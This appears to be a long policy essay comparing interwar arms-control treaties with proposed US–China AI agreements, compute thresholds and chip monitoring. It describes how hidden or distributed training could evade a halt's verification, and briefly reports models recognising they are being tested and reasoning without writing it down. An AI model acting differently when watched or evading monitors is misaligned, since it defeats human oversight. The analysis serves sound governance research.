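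This evidence adds to the usual account of the disarmament conference, in which Britain appears mainly as the defender of police bombing. But inspection would not have given France security or Germany equality, and the conference could not agree on either. The model also predicts that states will always find a deal when inspection carries no danger. But cruisers were about as easy to count as battleships, and the 1927 conference still failed because Britain and the United States wanted different fleets. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington naval treaty, although battleships had not become harder to see.

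### Military and civilian uses

Most technology has some civilian use, so *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) divides the dual-use problem into two parts. The first is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, which depends on appearance, production methods, deployment patterns and speed of conversion. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Greater integration makes inspection more dangerous, because a foreign officer checking battleships in a shipyard, for instance, could also learn about every other vessel there.

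They expect agreements to be easiest for specialised technology with an obvious military form, and hardest for widespread technology that looks the same in military and civilian use. To test this, they coded 24 technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. By their own scoring, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The sample includes technologies that governments never limited, which avoids the common mistake of studying only treaties. They do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome.

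Vaynman and Volpe code weapons over long periods, which fit the interwar cases poorly. They code fixed-wing aircraft from 1903 to 2020 as easy to tell apart from civilian ones. That is reasonable for a modern fighter, but negotiators in 1932 faced airliners that a factory could turn into bombers, and Coe and Vaynman treat this overlap as a main reason air limits failed. Vaynman and Volpe's chemical weapons case, which runs from 1850 to 2020, has a similar problem. It counts as a success for intrusive inspection, as their theory predicts for a specialised weapon that resembles ordinary industrial goods, but the inspections came with the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1925 governments avoided the dual-use problem by banning only the use of gas and leaving chemical plants alone.

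### The seven cases compared

The interwar cases differ on nearly every factor in these studies. In the table, "retaliation" includes any costly response to a violation, such as building more ships. A "political settlement" means an agreement on the disputes behind the arms competition.

| Case | Outcome | Military value | Visibility of violations | Clarity of rule | Fear of retaliation | States needed | Civilian overlap | Political settlement |
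|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German disarmament | Largely effective to 1932, over by 1935 | High | High for stocks, low for work abroad | Detailed, with gaps | Allied sanctions, later dropped | Germany, plus Allies to enforce | High | Imposed |
| Capital ships | Held to 1936 | High | High for numbers, low for weight | High | New building race | 3 | Low | Yes, until 1931 |
| Cruisers | No cap on totals until 1930, then mostly held to 1936 | Medium | High for numbers, low for weight | High | New building race | 3 | Low | Only that of 1922 |
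| Gas | Mostly held between major powers, broken in Ethiopia and China | Medium | High for use, low for stocks | High, except on tear gas | Strong between major powers | All likely enemies | High | No |
| Germ weapons | Broken by Japan, hardly tested elsewhere | Unproven | Low | High | Weak | All likely enemies | High | No |
| Bombing | No treaty; restraint collapsed in 1940 | High | High for damage, low for intent | Low | Strong at first | All likely enemies | High | No |
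| Submarines | Broken within weeks | High for Germany | High for most sinkings | Clear text, hard to follow | Weak | All likely enemies | Low | No |

Limits tended to hold when a victim could recognise a serious violation and respond in a way that would hurt the violator. No single factor separates the limits that held from those that failed, but these two together come closest. A rival could see a new battleship long before it was finished and order one of its own. Soldiers would recognise a gas bombardment, and both sides in Europe had gas to retaliate with.

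Most of the failures lacked one of these conditions. Britain could see its merchant ships sinking, but its surface fleet already kept most German trade off the oceans, so threatening to sink German merchant ships by submarine added little pressure. China could not prove to its own allies that Japan had spread plague. A government whose city had been bombed could bomb the enemy's cities in return, but could not tell whether the enemy had changed its policy or its bombers had got lost. In Germany the Allies had both the information and the means to act, but they stopped acting.

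Retaliation can also spread the violation it is meant to prevent. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that reciprocity was the main factor in whether armies obeyed the laws of war, and that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Democracies were somewhat slower to abandon a treaty that an enemy had broken, but one-sided restraint was rare. A limit that depends on retaliation is therefore safest when accidents are unlikely to be mistaken for attacks. Such a mistake nearly ended the restraint on gas at Kassel in 1943, and mistakes of this kind did help end the restraint on bombing.

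Military value only partly explains which limits held. Capital ships were as valuable as anything a government owned, yet the limits on them worked well because they spread the loss more evenly than the submarine rules did. Hughes's plan cut all three large navies roughly in proportion to their existing strength, so each kept much of its relative position. The submarine rules took almost nothing from Britain but required Germany to give up its best weapon against British imports. Royse's old rule that no state gives up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage therefore still allows states to limit effective weapons when their rivals accept similar cuts.

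Overlap with civilian industry and the number of states involved mattered mainly for limits on possession. Every industrial country had chemical plants, which made the proposed export ban unworkable but did not undermine a ban on use. For warships, France and Italy could stay outside the 1930 totals only because an escalator clause protected Britain. But having few parties did not guarantee success, since the 1927 talks deadlocked with only three.

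A political settlement helped the Washington treaty, and Japan's occupation of Manchuria undid much of that settlement. But arms limits do not always require one. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones, and Britain and Germany refrained from using gas even while trying to destroy each other. A settlement probably matters more for a limit that any party can leave by giving notice, as Japan did with the Washington treaty in 1934.

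Legal status is a poor predictor of whether a limit held, as Scharre and Lamberth also conclude from their longer list of cases. Neither Japan nor the United States had ratified the Geneva Protocol, yet there was almost no gas warfare between them. Germany had fully accepted the submarine protocol but violated it. Public horror is also a poor predictor. People in the 1930s dreaded the bomber at least as much as gas, and their fear led to a great deal of negotiation but no treaty.

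Limiting a weapon early made agreement easier but did not ensure that the agreement lasted. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states can more easily give up weapons their armed forces do not yet rely on, and they count later bans on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons in space among the successes. The germ-warfare clause passed easily, as their argument would predict, but it did not stop Japan from developing germ weapons.

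Scharre and Lamberth also recommend that early rules describe what a weapon is for and leave out technical details that will change. The laser ban does this by forbidding lasers designed to blind permanently. Many examples from the interwar record support the recommendation, from the gas "projectiles" of 1899 to the 10,000-ton battleship with 11-inch guns. But relying on purpose was a weakness of the 1923 Hague air rules, because it is harder to infer a crew's purpose from a bombing than a weapon's purpose from its design.

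### Claims that rest on one factor

Scharre and Lamberth accept that most successful bans concern weapons of modest value, but they consider it oversimplified to say, as sceptics often do, that states ban only useless weapons. Gas is one exception, because it forces an enemy to fight in masks, which restrict sight and breathing and spoil a soldier's aim. Allied planners in 1943 thought it could decide the battle on the Normandy beaches. The battleship is an even clearer exception if judged by what governments believed in 1922, since calling it obsolete relies on knowledge from 1941. The sceptics' argument also risks being circular, because a weapon that armies leave unused has little chance to prove its worth.

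A weaker version of the claim holds for war. None of the interwar rules could be relied on to restrain a government that thought a weapon might save it from defeat. In 1940, Britain considered using gas on its beaches if Germany invaded, even though it had only a small stock.

The interwar cases also contradict the common view that verification is essential, if verification means formal inspection. The Geneva Protocol and the Washington treaty had no inspectors. German disarmament, the one limit that did have them, failed after they left with violations on their list still unresolved. Scharre and Lamberth name several later agreements without formal verification, including the American–Russian treaty of 2002 on strategic warheads. They do consider it essential that states can see by some means whether their rivals are complying.

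Whether a limit holds depends partly on which violations others can see. The limit on heavy cruisers survived false tonnage reports because the hidden weight was too small to change the balance between fleets. Nobody could measure a rival's gas stocks, but this mattered little because the 1925 Geneva Protocol allowed them. The Protocol also banned the use of germ weapons, and that use could itself go undetected. If the Protocol had limited possession of gas, violations would have been similarly hard to detect, and inspection might have been indispensable.

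Some complete bans also failed, including the Versailles bans on German submarines and military aircraft and the ban on germ warfare. The most successful conditional rule may have been the ban on gas, since reservations had made it a no-first-use promise for several major powers. It was still complete in the sense that mattered to a soldier, because first use was unlawful against any target. That simplicity probably helped, but it is less clear that a limit has to forbid a weapon altogether to be simple.

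### What seven cases can support

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of seven factors. Even if each factor could only be high or low, there would be 128 possible combinations, and the table contains at most seven of them. The rule on gas was clearer than the rule on submarines and the threat of retaliation was stronger, but the weapons also differed in value, so comparing the two cases can't show which difference mattered. Comparisons within a case, such as Japan's use of gas against one enemy but not another, are more informative because more of the circumstances stay the same.

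The cases also affected one another. The cap on battleships pushed competition into cruisers. France objected to the submarine clauses of the 1922 treaty, so the gas ban in the same treaty never took effect. During the war, the threat that kept Germany from using gas came largely from Allied bombers, so the failure to limit bombing helped the limit on gas to hold. The same few governments made most of the decisions, and a change in one of them, such as Hitler's appointment in 1933, damaged several negotiations at once. Statistically, there may be only two or three independent cases.

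Scholars also disagree about what counts as success. Scharre and Lamberth ask whether an agreement restrained behaviour, and treat success as a matter of degree. Coe and Vaynman ask whether states reached a deal, and Vaynman and Volpe examine how technology complicated the design of such deals. Scharre and Lamberth therefore count the limits on submarines as a failure, while Vaynman and Volpe list submarines among the technologies on which states reached agreements. Both classifications are correct, because only the first is about how states behaved in war.

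Writers also disagree about what the agreements were supposed to achieve. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage over rivals, and argues that successful treaties have usually served more than one of these. The Washington treaty served all three for a time. It scrapped ships, stopped a race, and let each of the three main navies believe it had protected its position. Judged by advantage over rivals, it looked worse to Americans in 1941 than in 1922. The foreword to Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, applies a similar standard to a century of agreements and concludes that American faith in other parties' good behaviour repeatedly left the United States worse off. Stimson's reply about the naval treaties was that Congress would not have paid for the ships anyway. That reply applies here too, because a fair test has to compare each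 treaty with what governments would have done without it.

The table has its own bias because it includes only weapons that governments seriously tried to limit. It omits the freeze on field guns that Russia proposed in 1899 and the many weapons that no one suggested limiting between the wars. If governments seldom discussed limiting useful weapons at conferences, the table will make military value look less important than it was.

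The Second World War further complicates the comparison because it tested the rules on use, but the main naval limits had already lapsed by then. The Washington limits held only during fourteen years of peace, and the record does not show how they would have fared if war had come in 1930. The gas ban held through six years of war, but it did not face a hard test either, because Japan surrendered before the planned American invasion.

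## Proposed and negotiated limits on AI, to December 2026

Governments and researchers are discussing limits on artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposals would restrict only how armed forces use AI, while others would limit how powerful anyone may make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks and to warn each other of serious incidents. American officials said the two countries had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The two governments had announced no limit on capability.

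### The American–Chinese talks

President Donald Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September 2026. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about incidents. These terms are modest, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, called the result a pact. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task.

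Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. These gaps matter because reporting an accident also reveals something about what a government's laboratories can do. Without an agreed trigger, either side could stay silent and still claim to have kept its promise.

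Chinese leaders spoke more favourably of AI rules than American leaders did. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Trump resisted curbs. On 23 October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Wang did not propose a cap on capability, so his remarks do not show that China would accept one.

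US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans for the next round in a speech on 10 November. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. According to the same report, Trump had agreed to the alert system in September but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

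Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Russian version of China's official account, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Xi's position with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

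BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a broader agreement, but the only specific AI commitment Bessent announced afterwards concerned military decisions. Even if the leaders agreed on wider guardrails, neither government has published a text that would let anyone judge compliance.

The two countries were still competing over the chips needed to train AI models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes that remained after the meeting.

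### Human control of military decisions

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had made a narrower statement of this kind in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments already reserved that rare decision for their leaders.

The understanding reported from Shenzhen covers much more, and its scope is uncertain. Bessent described it in three ways in a single television interview, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes:

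- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version is much stricter than the other two. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would violate it, even though shooting down a missile is not a major military operation. None of the versions specifies what the human has to do. An officer who approved a thousand computer-selected targets at once would be involved in the attack without having judged any of them. A foreign government could not tell from the attack whether anyone had checked the list. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

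The wider negotiations concern autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty to which governments later added the ban on blinding lasers. Its parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement by consensus.

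Many delegations favour a rule that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects a commander cannot predict or control, and set conditions on the use of others, such as limits on where and for how long they may operate. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack people. The United States has preferred voluntary principles to a new treaty.

China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, and few armies would want such weapons.

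In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for additional talks on autonomous weapons in New York. Russia was one of the three. A majority in the Assembly can keep talks going, but it cannot bind states that refuse to join a treaty. The experts were due to report in November 2026 to the convention's review conference, where one state's objection can block a decision. Even a strong agreement on autonomous weapons would leave companies and governments free to train more capable general-purpose models.

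### A draft agreement on capability

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on the models themselves. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue that developers do not know how to make a superintelligence share human aims, and that one that did not share them might permanently disempower humanity or cause its extinction. They therefore want states to halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which they think could take decades.

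The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Other powerful states could join the council later, but it would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. The rules would eventually have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

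#### Training

A compute threshold is a limit or trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The draft has two:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring required |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper threshold is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the draft's limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider it worse to set the threshold too high than too low. People could keep using existing models, including those whose training exceeded the new limit.

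#### Chips

To enforce these thresholds, the coalition would have to know where AI chips are. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these specialised chips, and only a few factories make them. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to stop anyone smuggling them to an unmonitored site.

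Nobody could keep AI chips equivalent to more than sixteen Nvidia H100s together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second at its peak. At half that speed, sixteen would reach the lower training threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. A single hidden cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but anyone who wanted to pass the upper limit quickly would need many.

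Inspectors at monitored sites would check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones (inference). At first, they would need continuous physical access. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant devices built into the chips, which could reduce the number of inspections and allow more kinds of safe use.

#### Research

Limits on training alone would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. The draft would therefore prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Checks would include interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers.

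The restrictions on research are probably the hardest part of the agreement to write. Work that makes training cheaper also makes ordinary commercial AI cheaper, so a rule broad enough to stop dangerous progress would also stop much useful research. Scher and colleagues want narrow restrictions at first, but accept that the coalition might have to widen them.

#### Enforcement

The coalition would refuse chips and chipmaking supplies to countries that did not join. It could also impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, disrupt a project trying to build superintelligence. It would offer members security and access to AI for permitted uses.

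These measures would work best against a smaller country facing the United States and China together, and would be much weaker against either of those two. If one found that the other was cheating, its most credible threat would be to resume its own development, which would end the halt.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the agreement, so they include a plan for introducing it in stages. They also list its drawbacks. The world would miss out on some benefits of more capable AI, companies and investors would lose money, and inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. The agreement could also create new opportunities for authoritarian control, although they expect that danger to be greater without a halt.

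### Losing the option to stop

A government that does not want a halt now might still want the option of imposing one later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could remove that option. Barnett also co-wrote the 2025 draft, and the new paper uses the draft's plan as its model for a future halt, so it develops the same case and does not test it independently.

Barnett identifies fifteen developments that could make restraint harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

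| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training; new ways of building or running AI; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of models that act autonomously |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training across many small sites; failure of research restrictions; dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change |
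| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspection; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Barnett places the refusal of inspection, which may seem the largest obstacle today, in the easiest group. Most of the obstacles in the hardest group are technical changes that would persist even if governments later changed their minds. On this view, waiting for better relations between the United States and China could be a mistake, because the means of enforcing an agreement might disappear first. The ratings are Barnett's judgements, however, and Barnett admits that governments may not be able to tell when they have reached the point of no return.

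More efficient training is the clearest example. Estimates cited by Barnett suggest that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A year after the draft appeared, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations might therefore achieve what took between 3 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁵ when it appeared. DeepSeek-R1's training run is near the bottom of that range. By most of these estimates, the threshold that would have ruled out such a model in 2025 would now allow one just as capable. Governments could lower the threshold, but they would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. If one consumer graphics chip could eventually train a dangerous model, tracking chips would no longer work.

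Developers might also train a model across many small clusters, each within the legal size limit. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size limit or asking internet providers to look for unusual data traffic. A lower size limit would require more intrusive searches, and a skilled evader might disguise the traffic.

The biggest change would come once someone had trained a catastrophically dangerous model, because inspectors would have to control much smaller collections of chips than the halt on training requires. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could delete the dangerous model and still be unable to prove to a rival that no copy remained.

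Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could substantially help to develop a harmful successor, or that someone could modify to do so. The plan lets people run existing models freely because Barnett judges that none is in this category yet. A government that thought AI was already doing enough research to qualify would have to start monitoring AI use immediately. Restrictions on human researchers would also be less effective if AI could continue their work.

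Some threats to a future agreement could come from governments. A state that expected a ban might stockpile chips. Armed forces might refuse to open their data centres or classified research programmes even if these contained nothing forbidden, and rivals would have no way of confirming that. If nobody trusted the monitoring devices, the last resort would be to disconnect the chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that they had no power. That would be easier to verify, but it would end the useful services the draft is meant to preserve.

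### The case for keeping the lead

The main objection in Washington is that slowing down would let China overtake the United States. In June, Treasury Secretary Bessent said this was the greatest danger AI posed to the country (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). After Shenzhen, he told CNBC that the American lead was also the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks.

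This is a strong argument against the United States pausing alone, and Scher and colleagues agree with much of it. Their six-month estimate suggests that a country pausing alone would gain little time and lose its lead. They instead propose a joint halt, under which Chinese companies would also have to stop.

The United States would still lose more than China from a joint halt, because the leader gives up its advantage when everyone stops. Scher and colleagues openly accept this loss. American and Chinese officials would also have to trust that inspectors could find a secret project in the other's country. Hidden chips, military sites and better training methods give them reasons for doubt. Barnett's partial answer is that few researchers can advance the frontier, so other countries would probably notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. That is less reassuring if the programme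 relies on AI to do the research.

The dispute over China reflects a disagreement about whether the winner could control what it built. Reaching a controllable superintelligence first could bring enormous power, and even a lead of a few months might be decisive. But if its owner could not control it, an American victory would be little safer than a Chinese one. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and argue that governments would not accept a risk of that size from any other technology. Someone who thought the risk was far smaller could reasonably put more weight on reaching superintelligence first.

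People outside the institute also support a limit. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. A halt could also appeal to people who worry mainly about unemployment, war or criminal use of AI. But supporting a delay does not commit anyone to a particular threshold or to allowing foreign inspectors into data centres.

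Bessent sees no conflict between competing with China and agreeing to keep humans involved in military operations. That is plausible for a rule on use, since both countries can follow the rule while building better models. A limit on capability would restrict the competition itself, and some current American policies could make such a limit harder to verify. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy, as it tried to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, the world will have a second chip industry outside the small group of suppliers that the draft agreement relies on to track new chips.

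## Does the interwar record apply to AI?

The interwar treaties are in some respects a closer precedent for limiting AI than nuclear weapons, which writers usually cite, because several unequal powers negotiated the treaties and they covered ships and weapons that barely existed. But the comparison is useful only where the conditions behind the interwar results also hold for AI, and some hold much more than others.

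### Tonnage and computing power

Tonnage was a rough but useful measure of a warship's power. Guns, armour and engines are heavy, so heavier ships were usually stronger. The designers of the *Deutschland* got more out of each ton, but their 10,000-ton ship was still weaker than a 30,000-ton battleship. Compute thresholds rest on similar reasoning, since models trained with more operations tend to be more capable. Inspectors can also look for a large training run before the model is finished, much as attachés could look for a large hull.

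Compute becomes a poor measure of capability much faster, however. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, through better algorithms or data. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, towards the low end of the 3- to 60-fold range that Barnett cites, that limit would weaken as follows.

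| Years after the limit begins | Operations that a 10²⁴ run could match, at the original efficiency | Threshold needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

After about nine months, a permitted training run could produce a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1, which took four times the limit to train. After two years and seven months, the limit would have to fall to 10²² operations to keep permitted models from becoming more capable. The draft requires no approval for runs below that level. If warship design had improved at the same rate, a 10,000-ton cruiser designed a year after the Washington conference would have matched a 60,000-ton battleship.

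This example assumes that research continues freely. The draft would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and that ban should slow the erosion if governments can enforce it. Some of the largest efficiency gains help big training runs more than small ones, so runs kept under a low cap would benefit less from them. But an agreement that limited only compute would need a new limit every year.

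Recent figures suggest that existing thresholds already miss some frontier models. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations to identify these models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish wants regulators to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that tenfold cut would offset about fifteen months of progress.

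Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies also need it for experiments and for generating training data. This is a reason to limit a developer's total stock of chips as well as the size of each run, much as the Washington treaty capped whole fleets as well as individual ships.

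Another possible measure is pretraining loss. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

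A model's loss reflects better algorithms, which a count of operations misses. But a company could easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing how it ends a training run, because customers do not pay for a low loss. Faking a low score on tests of the finished model would be harder, since the company would have to sell a worse product or lie. However, nobody can run these tests until the model is finished.

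Kaplan would therefore combine several measures, including loss, capability and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its compute. None of these measures has an agreed unit yet. For example, when Anthropic compared capability scores, it tested Claude with its best internal settings but OpenAI's models with the public ones. The naval negotiators of 1921 also lacked an agreed unit and had to invent standard displacement.

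### Shipyards and data centres

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, sees promise in monitoring large training clusters through their size and power needs, but adds that the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector at a data centre would still have to find out what the chips were doing, whereas a naval attaché could tell what a battleship was for by seeing its hull.

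Daley examines a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them, without capping them. The naval treaty of 1936 is a closer precedent than the Washington treaty because its members had to report each ship's design before they started building. This gave members advance notice of one another's ships, but not of Japan's, because Japan had not signed.

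Someone who knew everything about a data centre might still not know how capable its models are. In December Anthropic published figures that covered three models it had not released. 机器之心 reports that the newest scored 186.3 on the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, against 179.4 for its best public model. Outsiders could have counted Anthropic's chips without learning about this difference. American naval intelligence similarly knew that the *Yamato* existed but badly underestimated its size.

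Training is also getting easier to hide. At half their peak speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about four months for a run of 10²⁶ operations, while 1,000 chips could do a run of 10²⁵ in the same time. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the Claude figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Someone replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models, so the strongest may have needed more. That is a fair correction, but it helps such agreements only until better methods bring the strongest models below the same level of compute.

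Closer inspection would help, but inspectors might learn secrets. Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's argument about the danger of inspection to AI and finds that the fear of spying can reinforce itself. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors see. The other side is then less sure of compliance, and opponents of the agreement in that country demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI can speed up this cycle because the systems that detect a forbidden training run can also infer a laboratory's plans from harmless-looking records.

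The research organisation METR ran into this difficulty in 2026, in a private assessment of how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because this evidence could have helped rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. This arrangement may satisfy readers who trust METR, but a rival government would have to trust the inspectors without seeing their evidence.

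Daley wants monitoring systems that separate proof of compliance from everything else, and that let the inspected party check what the inspectors have collected. Nobody has yet shown that this would work against a hostile state. How much doubt is acceptable is also not a purely technical question. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley says neither figure came from the science of detecting explosions. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

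### The cruiser of an AI limit

If governments capped pretraining, competition would probably move to reinforcement learning. Figures that 机器之心 collected show how much this second stage can add.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule barring models with losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a stronger model that scored twelve points higher. Substituting permitted ships for forbidden ones did much less damage to the Washington treaty, because a heavy cruiser was still much weaker than a battleship.

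The substitute, intense reinforcement learning, might also be more dangerous. Kaplan argues that it magnifies any mistake in how developers reward a model, and Anthropic uses thousands of separate training tasks in which such mistakes can occur. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the larger ones misbehaved less, with scores from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

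A threshold that counted every operation used in training, including reinforcement learning, would close this gap. But developers could then let a finished model compute for longer on each question, which Daley points out can add new capabilities without another training run. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that companies could also use a pretraining pause to look for better training methods. Naval negotiators took eight years to limit the total tonnage of cruisers. An AI agreement would need to bring substitutes under its rules much faster.

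### Airliners, chemicals and general-purpose models

Interwar governments restricted gas without regulating chemical plants by banning its use, but they never agreed on a way to limit bombers that would also stop countries from converting airliners for the same purpose. AI looks more like the aircraft problem, and is harder in one respect, because an airliner needed guns and bomb racks to become a bomber, whereas a user may need only different instructions to switch a model from writing software to attacking computer networks.

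A use ban could still cover particular military applications, such as weapons that choose their own targets, but it would not prevent harm that arose while a company was training or testing a model. The general purpose criterion, which defines a chemical weapon by its owner's purpose, would not help much either, because inspectors could not easily judge how much AI capability a hospital or a software company needs.

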